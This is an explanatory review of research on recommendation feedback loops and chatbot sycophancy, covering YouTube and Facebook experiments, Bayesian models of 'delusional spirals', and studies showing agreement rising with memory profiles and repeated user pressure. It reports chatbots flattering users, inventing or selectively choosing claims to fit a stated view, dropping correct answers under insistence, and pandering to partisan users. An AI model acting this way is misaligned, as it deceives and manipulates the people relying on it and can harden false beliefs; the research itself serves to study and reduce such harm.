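The background videos raised the share of news in people's recommendations from about 8% to 16%. These participants watched about one more news video per active day than the control group, and still watched somewhat more in the week after the extension stopped playing news. The banner had no detectable effect. If viewing only reflected demand, changing the recommendations should have had little effect on what people watched, and an appeal to their own interests might have had more.

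Yu and colleagues also estimated both halves of the loop from one day to the next. An extra percentage point of news among a person's recommendations raised the share of news in their viewing by 0.16 points. An extra point of news in their viewing raised the share in their recommendations by only 0.02. Multiplying the two gives the strength of the whole loop:

0.16 × 0.02 = 0.0032

An extra percentage point of news in the recommendations would add only about a three-hundredth of a point to later recommendations, so a loop this weak would fade. The calculation leaves out effects that take longer than a day, which matters because news still made up 19% of recommendations in the week after the background videos stopped. It also covers only ordinary news, and the loop could be stronger for someone who really wants to watch conspiracy videos. The extra news had no detectable effect on participants'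 attitudes or on how much they watched extremist and conspiracy channels.

### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 participants to test whether the videos people watch change their opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube and stocked it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They collected YouTube's actual recommendations for those videos and changed the mix.

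In the first three experiments, people watched a starting video and then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just seen, while for the others the suggestions were evenly split. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about the issue a week before the session and again right after it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

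The smallest effect these experiments could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on the experiment. For comparison, the score would rise by 0.04 if 16% of people moved one step to the right on every five-point question.

The slanted suggestions changed what people watched, lowering the share of liberal videos that conservatives chose by 12 percentage points and raising the share that liberals chose by 6. Opinions mostly stayed the same. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, in which the suggestions made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

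Among moderates who saw slanted suggestions, those who had started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who had started with a liberal one. This suggests that the survey could detect persuasion. With balanced suggestions, the starting video made no discernible difference, which hints that the slant had a small effect.

The fourth experiment tested directly for a rabbit-hole effect. Participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions.

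These results support the demand view less than they first appear to. People chose videos from their own side only 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had picked at random, so the suggestions influenced their viewing at least as much as their politics did. This preference may have been small partly because people often couldn't tell a video's slant from its thumbnail, although they did better than chance.

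### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a set of experiments that lasted three months around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). For about half of them, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the space went to sources with no clear leaning.

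None of the eight main measures of opinion, including hostility between parties, extremity of views and belief in false claims, changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also found some direct evidence of demand for like-minded posts, in that people whose feeds contained fewer of them were more likely to react to, comment on or share the ones they did see.

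Another of the experiments, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave people chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw a larger share of political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly. Removing reshared posts in a further experiment did not change opinions either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

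These results may have an explanation other than demand. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and people also get political information from television, friends and other websites, so even a large change to the feed may have changed only a small part of what they heard about the election.

### How well the demand view holds up

Liu and colleagues defend their short sessions by noting that similar experiments in the same journal exposed people to persuasive material for a median of 101 seconds, and that some very brief exposures do change opinions. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a few extreme videos can transform a viewer, but a weaker one to the argument that small differences compound. In the earlier example of a feed whose user clicks on extreme videos 1.2 times as often as others, four rounds would raise the extreme share only from 10%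 to 19%. The experiments also fixed the degree of slant in advance, so participants' choices could not make the suggestions more one-sided over time.

The timing of the research is a bigger problem for claims about YouTube. Chen and colleagues and Hosseinmardi and colleagues collected their data after the 2019 changes, and both groups say their results may not apply to the earlier system. If the changes worked, the low figures would be evidence that a recommender's design matters a great deal. Two things count against this reading. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research covering 2016 to 2019 also found that a few people did most of the extreme viewing, and Liu and colleagues used suggestions more slanted than YouTube's own. The viewing records in the Chen and Hosseinmardi studies also come only from computers, so they miss what people watch on their phones.

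Averages can also hide a vulnerable minority, and even 1% of American adults is more than 2.5 million people. If 1% of Facebook users moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would shift by 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for the Meta experiment to rule out. Nyhan and colleagues checked for differences between groups, and none of their 272 estimates was significant. But they divided people by broad traits such as ideology and digital literacy, which might not identify the few people at risk.

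Finally, removing an algorithm may not undo its earlier effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching off X's algorithm did little, partly because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. The Facebook results are therefore consistent with feeds having no effect, but also with feeds having had their effect years ago. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the results depended on how long people had been on Facebook, which makes the second possibility somewhat less likely. They also say that experiments on new users are needed, and that adding like-minded posts might have more effect than removing them.

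Arguments about chatbots can therefore rely on the claim that recommendations change what people watch and keep supplying extreme material to a small group who already want it, but not on the claim that feeds have pushed ordinary users to extremes. If chatbots are similar, the people most at risk would be those who arrive with a strong suspicion and keep returning to it, and a study of average users could easily miss them.

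## Why repeated agreement can harden a belief even in a careful reasoner

Someone who keeps bringing the same suspicion to a chatbot can become certain of it without any obvious mistake in reasoning. Two papers from February 2026 argue this mathematically. Chandra and colleagues simulate long conversations with a chatbot that tends to agree, and Batista and Griffiths calculate the effect of such a chatbot on a whole group of users. The users in both models reason correctly from what they are told, but most wrongly assume the chatbot is giving them a fair sample of the facts.

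### How evidence changes the odds

Suppose Ruth is undecided, and thinks it equally likely that flu shots are dangerous and that they are safe. Her odds are 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%. Odds of 3 to 1 would mean three chances of danger for every one of safety, or 75%. Bayes' rule says how far a new piece of evidence should move her:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the shots are dangerous ÷ chance of it if they are safe)

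In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, every fact is either alarming or reassuring. An alarming fact has a 3/5 chance of turning up if the shots are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, since even safe shots produce some frightening stories. An alarming fact therefore multiplies Ruth's odds that the shots are dangerous by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and a reassuring one divides them by 1.5. One alarming fact raises her estimate of the probability of danger from 50% to 60%.

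To be 99% sure of danger she needs odds of 99 to 1. If she has heard eleven more alarming facts than reassuring ones, her odds are about 86 to 1. With a lead of twelve they are about 130 to 1, and she is over 99% sure:

1.5¹² ≈ 130

This reasoning is sound if the facts reach her at random. If the shots are safe, only about 40 of every 100 facts are alarming, so alarming facts rarely get twelve ahead of reassuring ones. Even if she collected facts forever, the chance of this ever happening would be (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

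### A chatbot that supports whatever Ruth says

Chandra and colleagues' model of a conversation repeats four steps:

1. Ruth states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that the shots are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so and a 30% chance that she says they are safe.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts from the world.
3. It replies with one claim.
4. Ruth updates her odds by Bayes' rule, which changes what she is likely to say in the next round.

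The third step depends on the sycophancy rate π, the chance that a given reply is sycophantic. In a sycophantic reply, the chatbot makes the claim that best supports what Ruth has just said, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. The chatbot has no position of its own on vaccines. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50% to 70% as a rough guide to π in real systems.

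In the simulations, a naive user is one who takes every reply to be a true fact picked at random. Vaccinations are always safe, and a user enters a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if she becomes at least 99% sure within 100 rounds that vaccinations are dangerous. The 99% threshold represents the point at which someone might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, with all users starting at 50%. Spirals were very rare at π = 0, but half of the naive users spiralled at π = 1, because no information from the world reached them and they became certain of whichever view they happened to voice early on. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model with 50 rounds instead of 100 and got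 similar results, with 44.5% of naive users spiralling at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents claims at random, whatever the user has said, and it caused fewer spirals at every rate than the chatbot that agrees with the user. If all its claims are random, Ruth's belief follows a series of coin tosses, and she has about a 23% chance of reaching a lead of twelve within 100 rounds. Agreement roughly doubles that chance because it makes the next alarming reply more likely once she has started to worry.

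Each alarming reply moves Ruth one step towards the false belief, multiplying her odds of danger by 1.5, and each reassuring reply moves her one step back. If she is 60% sure of danger and every reply is sycophantic, 60 replies in 100 are alarming and 40 are reassuring, so each reply moves her an average of 0.2 steps towards the false belief. This push grows as she becomes surer. An honest reply moves her an average of 0.2 steps towards the truth, whatever she believes. If half of the replies are honest and half are sycophantic, the two pushes cancel when she is exactly 60% sure. Below this tipping point she tends to drift towards the truth, and above it she tends to drift away from the truth.

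### A chatbot that never lies

Chandra and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to stop the chatbot from inventing things. Their restricted chatbot reports only true facts but can still choose which of its two facts to mention. They liken it to a chatbot that looks up and cites sources but is still trained to win users' approval.

Their paper reports the simulations but doesn't derive tipping points, which can be calculated from its numbers. When the shots are safe, both facts are reassuring 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), both are alarming 16% of the time, and one is reassuring and the other alarming 48% of the time. A sycophantic reply can support Ruth's worry whenever at least one fact is alarming.

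| What Ruth says | Chance of an alarming reply | Chance of a reassuring reply | Average push towards the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shots are dangerous | 64% | 36% | +0.28 steps |
| The shots are safe | 16% | 84% | −0.68 steps |

If p is her confidence that the shots are dangerous, and every reply is sycophantic, the average push is

0.28p − 0.68(1 − p) = 0.96p − 0.68

This is zero when p is about 0.71. So once Ruth is more than 71% sure of danger, a chatbot that tells her only true facts will, on average, make her more sure. Starting from 50%, she gets there once she has heard three more alarming facts than reassuring ones.

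Honest replies move the tipping point up. If a share π of the replies are sycophantic, the average push becomes

π(0.96p − 0.68) − 0.2(1 − π)

At π = 0.5, the tipping point is about 92%. If π is below about 0.42, the push is towards the truth even when Ruth is almost certain of the false belief, so there is no tipping point and only a run of bad luck can produce a spiral. The table compares this chatbot with one that invents claims and with one that chooses from five true facts instead of two.

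| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Tipping point if it invents claims | If it picks from two true facts | If it picks from five true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 71% | 54% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% | 58% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% | 65% |
| 30% | 73% | none | 79% |
| 10% | none | none | none |

Chandra and colleagues used two facts for convenience, which makes truthfulness look more protective than it would be on a subject like vaccines, where a chatbot can choose from thousands of true stories. With five facts, the truthful chatbot is already nearly as dangerous as the one that invents things. A chatbot that reported all its facts every time could not select among them, so a rule requiring balance would help more here than a rule against false statements.

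A tipping point describes only the average, and Ruth's outcome also depends heavily on her starting belief and luck. With two facts, constant sycophancy and no limit on the length of the conversation, a naive user who starts out 50% sure that the shots are dangerous has about a 15% chance of becoming 99% sure. The chance is about 3% for a user who starts at 31%, which may be closer to Ruth's original mild suspicion, and 57% for one who starts at 77%.

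In the simulations, truthfulness reduced spirals, but they still became more common as the rate of sycophancy, π, rose. Even at π = 0.1, they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. There is no tipping point at that rate, so the extra spirals must come from luck. Occasional sycophancy weakens the pull back to the truth, from 0.2 steps per reply to about 0.15 for a user who is nearly certain, so a run of bad luck can move her further from it.

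The first step assumes that Ruth sometimes voices the view she thinks less likely, which gives the chatbot a chance to reassure her. This assumption may make the truthful chatbot look safer than it is. If she always voiced the view she thinks more likely, the tipping point would fall to 50% for any π above 0.42.

### Users who suspect sycophancy

The other remedy Chandra and colleagues tested is a warning. A warned user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often, so she starts by treating every value of π as equally likely. After each reply she revises both her estimate of π and her belief about the shots.

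Suppose for simplicity that Ruth knows she is talking to the truthful chatbot and that all its replies are sycophantic. She says the shots are dangerous, and it mentions an alarming fact. It could have found one 84% of the time if the shots were dangerous and 64% of the time if they were safe, so she should multiply her odds that they are dangerous by only 1.31. If it gives a reassuring fact instead, it must have had no alarming one available, and she should divide those odds by 2.25. She should therefore give agreement less weight than it seems to deserve and disagreement more. With this correction, her belief moves towards the truth on average, however confident she already is. If the chatbot invented its claims and always agreed, she should ignore it.

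Warned users in the simulations had to learn π from the conversation, and some learned too slowly. When the chatbot could invent claims, spirals were significantly more common than at baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. They became less common at 0.6 and above, because constant agreement is easy to spot. But users who spotted it mostly stayed near 50% confidence, so they avoided the false belief without learning the true one.

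When the remedies were combined, with warned users talking to the truthful chatbot, spirals were still significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. They were also more common than when warned users talked to a chatbot that could invent claims. Chandra and colleagues suspect that a chatbot leaves fewer signs for users to detect when it only selects among true facts.

All these rates are small, however. PPC Land points out that the scale on the chart for warned users stops at 1.5%, while the one for naive users runs to 60%. In Konigsberg's shorter simulations, fewer than 0.2% of warned users spiralled at any value of π.

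Few warned users can become 99% sure of a danger that doesn't exist if they understand how the chatbot works. Imagine 10,000 such users, with the shots dangerous for half of them and safe for the other half. Of every 100 users who become 99% sure that the shots are dangerous, at least 99 are right. At most 5,000 people can be right about the danger, so no more than about 50 can be wrong, which is 1% of those for whom the shots are safe. This limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates the users thought possible, so the figure can be somewhat higher at a particular rate. The finding that even ideal reasoners are vulnerable is therefore a strong result for naive users but a weak one for warned users.

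Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Their point is a fair warning but not an estimate, because they chose the model's numbers for plausibility rather than fitting them to real conversations.

Real people may also do worse than the model's warned users because they enjoy being agreed with. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined what users wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 1.3% of the discussions described losing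 trust because ChatGPT validated everything, which made its feedback meaningless, while about 10% expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour. People who post about a problem aren't typical users, but the figures suggest that people can notice sycophancy without discounting it.

### How everyone can grow surer while the average stays put

Batista and Griffiths assume a subtler kind of sycophancy. Their chatbot produces the sort of evidence that would turn up if the user's hypothesis were true, rather than the most agreeable claim. This evidence includes the occasional fact that counts against the hypothesis.

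Suppose 1,000 people are each 60% sure that flu shots are dangerous, with the same 3/5 and 2/5 chances as before. About 600 of them tell the chatbot that the shots are dangerous and 400 that they are safe. The 600 get 360 alarming facts and 240 reassuring ones. The 400 get 160 alarming facts and 240 reassuring ones. Altogether, 520 people hear something alarming and move to 69%, while 480 hear something reassuring and move to 50%. The new average is

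0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%

which is where they began.

Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any number of hypotheses and any kind of evidence. Write p(h) for a user's belief in a hypothesis h before the reply, and p(d | h) for the chance of a fact d if h is true. Bayes' rule makes the new belief in h equal to p(d | h) p(h), divided by the total chance of d under all the hypotheses together. To get the average new belief, one multiplies by the chance that the chatbot produces d, and adds up over all possible facts. But the chatbot draws d from the users' own hypotheses, in proportion to how strongly they believe them, so its chance of producing d is the same total that Bayes' rule divided by. The two cancel:

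average new belief in h = sum over all d of p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

The users get back the evidence their beliefs led them to expect, and on average such evidence can't change those beliefs. Facts drawn from the real world would have brought the users closer to the truth.

If Ruth keeps telling the chatbot that the shots are dangerous, it keeps drawing facts as if that were true, and her confidence rises by an average of 0.2 steps per reply. Starting from 50%, she would need about 60 replies to become 99% sure. If all 1,000 people carried on like this, about 600 would end up certain that the shots are dangerous and about 400 certain that they are safe. The average would still be 60%, so a study that measured only average opinion would find no effect.

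The average stays the same because the chatbot passes on some contrary evidence. A chatbot that always supported the stated opinion, as Chandra and colleagues' does at π = 1, would increase any lean in the group. In this group, 600 people would hear something alarming and 400 something reassuring, and the average would rise to 61.5% after one reply.

In Batista and Griffiths' result, beliefs harden without escalating. Each user becomes surer of the hypothesis they started with but has no reason to adopt a more extreme one. Their number-guessing experiment tested the prediction about confidence. Chandra and colleagues' model can't show escalation because it contains only two positions. A user who goes from 50% confidence to certainty has changed her mind a great deal, but the model has no more extreme position for her to adopt.

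### Adding a more extreme belief

Konigsberg lists the model's restriction to two possibilities as a limitation, and suggests that distortions could compound when beliefs depend on one another. Extending the model to three possibilities shows how. Suppose Ruth starts 50% sure that the shots are safe, 45% sure that they are dangerous but there is no cover-up, and 5% sure that they are dangerous and officials are covering it up. Suppose also that alarming facts are equally likely under both dangerous possibilities. After hearing twelve more alarming facts than reassuring ones, she gives the cover-up a probability of about 10% and danger without a cover-up 89%.

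The probability of the extreme belief has doubled, but only because both alarming beliefs have become more likely. It is still one-ninth as likely as the milder belief, and more facts of the same kind would not change that ratio. Agreement alone therefore would not shift Ruth from the milder belief to the extreme one. The chatbot would have to supply claims that fit a cover-up better than they fit ordinary danger. Chatbots that extend a user's claims, like those in the delusional conversations described earlier, could well do this.

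### Information from outside the conversation

In both models, the chatbot is the user's only source of information. Suppose Ruth also hears facts from a doctor or a newspaper that reports them fairly. If the shots are safe, each of these facts moves her an average of 0.2 steps towards the truth. Once she is nearly certain of danger, a chatbot that invents claims and always agrees moves her a full step the other way with every reply, so she would need five outside facts per reply to stay where she is. With the truthful chatbot that has two facts, she would need about 1.4. If only half of the truthful chatbot's replies were sycophantic, one outside fact for every five replies would be enough. These figures assume that she trusts her doctor as much as the chatbot and doesn't seek out only doctors who share her worry.

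Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different kind of model. They treat belief as a quantity that changes continuously, and assume that people tend to drift back to doubt when nothing reinforces their view. For someone with no initial leaning, their equation is

rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh H

H is the logarithm of the odds, so it is zero at 50%. The strength of the feedback, a, is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery, and r is the strength of the pull back to doubt. Sinh H is close to H when H is small and grows very fast when H is large. In the model, if a is less than 2r, the user always returns to 50%, so sycophancy does no lasting harm. If a is greater than 2r, even a slight leaning grows until the pull back balances it, which leaves the user confident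 but not close to complete certainty. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, the balance is at about 90% confidence.

Ghosh and colleagues then let the chatbot bring in evidence from the internet. Authentic evidence can reverse a false belief if it is strong enough. But if the chatbot picks sources that match the user's conviction, the feedback grows stronger as the user gives sources more weight. A careful person who asks for citations and takes them seriously could then be worse off than one who ignores them, unless she also checks how the chatbot chose them. Ghosh and colleagues have not fitted the model to real users, so the real-world values of its thresholds are unknown.

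Other people are another source of information. A follow-up paper, *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), places chatbot users in a social network, where each person is also influenced by their contacts. Without outside help, the whole network can stay stuck in a false belief, but a few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth can correct it. If the teachers start out as mistaken as everyone else, a small number who learn quickly help more than a larger number who learn slowly. This result is partly built into the model, which assumes that the teachers move steadily towards the truth and ignore everyone around them.

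The harm can also spread to people the user talks to. Konigsberg adds a listener who talks with a chatbot user for ten rounds. After talking to a naive user of an always-sycophantic chatbot, the listener's confidence in the truth was 11.4 percentage points lower than after talking to a user of an impartial one. With a warned user, the gap was still 9.8 points. Konigsberg concludes that warned users protect themselves but pass on nearly as much bias. However, in both cases the listener may mainly be missing the accurate information that a user of an impartial chatbot would have passed on. Warned users of the sycophantic chatbot stay near 50% confidence in the truth, and naive users also average about 50%, because half of them are certain of each view.

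### Arguments the user already knows

Naive users treat each reply as new evidence. If Ruth gave every reply half its normal weight, she would need a lead of 23 alarming replies, rather than twelve, to become 99% sure. Her belief would harden more slowly, but the tipping points would not move, because they depend only on how many replies point each way. Recognising repetition would help more. If there were only five different alarming facts and she counted each once, her confidence would rise from 50% to no more than 88%. Repetition is harder to recognise when a chatbot can reword an old point or invent a new one.

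In the models, the chatbot also has no views or knowledge beyond the facts it draws in each round. A real chatbot can explain the balance of the evidence and give arguments on both sides in a single reply. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) test whether this matters. In their experiment, 1,500 people made choices in ten of 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before each choice, people said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the task with a chatbot, and others decided without one.

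The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If every argument carried the same weight, people should have moved further in the direction they were leaning. A version prompted to be more sycophantic weakened this convergence, but even that version did not push people significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

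Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its agreeableness. The improved accuracy in tasks that had a right answer supports this. People have probably already thought of many of the arguments for their own side, so hearing them again adds little, while an unfamiliar objection can change their minds. If so, the models' main error is giving every argument equal weight. But the experiment covers single decisions, while Ruth returns to the same worry many times. By the tenth conversation the chatbot's objections would be familiar too, and no participant in the experiment had that many conversations.

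Finally, both papers keep the chatbot's behaviour fixed. Ghosh and colleagues describe Gallacher's extension of Chandra and colleagues' model, in which sycophancy increases as the user becomes more satisfied, and spirals develop faster. The tipping points suggest this could matter a good deal. With a truthful chatbot that chooses between two facts, a user who is 85% sure of a false belief drifts back towards the truth if 40% of the replies are sycophantic. If the chatbot learns what she likes and the share rises to 70%, she drifts towards certainty in the false belief.

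## Whether chatbots agree more as they learn who the user is

It matters for the feedback loop whether real chatbots become more sycophantic as they learn about a user. In 2024, Nehring and colleagues reported that chatbots were echo chambers because they tended to agree with their users, but developers have since replaced the models of that time. Newer studies test whether chatbots agree more as a conversation continues, or as they store information about the user.

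### Two weeks of real conversations

Most tests of sycophancy begin with an empty conversation, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American students each asked GPT-4.1 Mini everyday questions in one continuous chat, averaging 90 questions per student. The researchers then asked several models new questions with and without a student's conversation as context.

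One test measured agreeableness in personal advice. The researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only stories in which the forum had decided they did. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the user had done something wrong. The models saw either a student's whole conversation or a memory profile, a summary of the user drawn from that conversation.

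| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the conversation (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it summarised, which Jain and colleagues suspect was partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. How accurately a model had judged a student's personality made no significant difference. Conversations that contained nothing about the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain suggests in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that a conversation's length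 may sometimes matter more than its content. Much of the increase in this test therefore seems to have had little to do with who the user was.

The other test measured how closely political explanations mirrored the user's views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as abortion or taxes. Students then rated how well each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. On average, giving the model a student's conversation made no significant difference to the ratings. But when the model could infer the student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views than when it could infer nothing.

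In this second test, what the model knew about the user did matter. The question also made mirroring easy, since a model that has to pick one policy can choose one the user will like without saying anything false. Neither test can show whether agreement rises steadily, because the researchers compared answers with and without two weeks of context, not the first week with the second. They also had to build their own memory profiles, since companies don't give researchers access to their products' memory features.

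### What memory keeps and what it loses

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta tested 14 models to see whether a profile has to describe the right person to affect how much a model agrees (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, October 2026). Each of the 3,298 test messages was written to get the model to agree with a particular invented user. The researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting or qualifying.

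A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points. These results seem to conflict with Jain's advice test, in which unrelated text had an effect and understanding the user did not. The results may differ because Meta's researchers wrote each message to suit a particular user, whereas the Reddit stories had no connection with the students.

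The effect also depended on the profile's position. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the total increase was only 2.4 to 3.5 points. The profile had the most effect when it was next to the message, which is where chatbot applications place remembered summaries, according to Dobson.

A memory system also has to select what to store. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, June 2026) tested three systems that developers can add to a chatbot: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. In each test, a simulated user expressed a misconception in a short conversation. The model later answered a question on which the misconception pointed to the wrong option, using either the full conversation or a memory system's notes on it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had got right with no context.

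| What GPT-5.2 had in front of it | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The very high figures come from the moral questions, where a model given a note about what the user considers right may be answering as the user would. The increases were small on science and medicine questions.

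Bensal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the step where the system turns a conversation into notes, because the notes include the user's claim but leave out the chatbot's correction. With Mem0, sycophancy on the moral questions was about the same whether the chatbot had originally supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake.

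In Ruth's case, a system like Mem0 might record that she thinks flu shots are dangerous but not that the chatbot disagreed. The chatbot's later answers would then start from her claim without the rebuttal, and a loop could begin even though the chatbot disagreed at first.

This is a design problem, which Bensal and colleagues reduced by also storing the chatbot's side of the conversation or by summarising the whole exchange. Memory can also correct errors. When the stored belief was true, models that had been wrong switched to the right answer on 72 to 87% of the moral questions. The results may not apply to ChatGPT or Gemini, whose memory systems the study did not test.

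### Several rounds of pressure

Agreement can also grow within a single conversation if the user keeps insisting. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models, including some of the newest. A simulated user sent five messages in each conversation, adapting to the replies and often pressing for a particular answer. A conversation counted as a failure if the model gave unjustified agreement, praise or advice at any point.

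Across 390 such conversations, Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2%, GPT-6-Astra in 27.4%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 42.3%, GLM 5.3 in 55.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted, without offering new evidence. The researchers designed the conversations to provoke sycophancy and kept the harder of two versions where they could, so these figures aren't estimates of everyday behaviour.

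Of the failures that the researchers' automated judge singled out, 94% came after the first of the five replies, compared with the 80% expected if they were spread evenly. On average, each later reply was about four times as likely as the first to contain one of these failures, so a test that stops after one reply would miss most of them. But the simulated users often increased the pressure as the conversation went on, so the rise may reflect their insistence more than anything the model had learned about them.

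Other evidence on repeated pressure is mixed. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three models gave up correct answers more often after several rounds of a wrong opinion than after one round. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that interpret images and found that pressure over several turns made their reasoning less sycophantic on every dataset except one of questions about pathology images.

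In July 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann compared models by release date and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024, although every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A developer's instructions can make a large difference. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, failures fell to 3.1% for GPT-6-Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

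### Simulated partisans

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used political conversations to test whether a chatbot gives different users different accounts of the same subject. In January and February 2026, they had simulated users talk to ChatGPT (using GPT-4o) and Grok. Each user had one of five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The simulated users argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology outright. The researchers repeated each combination of identity and tone 100 times.

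*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots came to agree with the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations. This figure relies on the judgement of the simulated user, a language model (DeepSeek-V3.2) instructed to persuade the chatbot. It ended the chat with one codeword if it judged that it had succeeded and another if it judged that it never would. One simulated user might count a partial concession as agreement while another might not. The paper describes pandering as strongest among extreme and confrontational users, yet by the codeword measure confrontational users reached agreement in 50 to 89% of conversations, depending on their identity, compared with 68 to 98% for sympathetic users. This may be because confrontational users were harder to satisfy.

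Some of the agreement was also reasonable. The mainstream liberal user believed that American elections are overwhelmingly secure, which is accurate, so a chatbot can endorse it. The mainstream conservative user believed that vaccines can be beneficial but that nobody should mandate them without accountability, which is largely a matter of values. Agreement with both sides is better evidence of sycophancy than the rate of agreement with either one, but the codeword doesn't show which of a user's claims the chatbot accepted.

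Bisbee and colleagues checked whether the simulated users had changed their positions. They had GPT-4o, the same model they were testing in ChatGPT, judge the conversations, and it judged that the simulated users had held their position in over 85% of conversations for most combinations of identity, tone and topic. The researchers regard their results as an upper limit, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do.

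The news sources the chatbots recommended didn't depend on the codeword. Grok made 95% of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the two conservative identities and 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberal ones. ChatGPT also adjusted its recommendations to the user, though it suggested liberal and centrist sources more widely.

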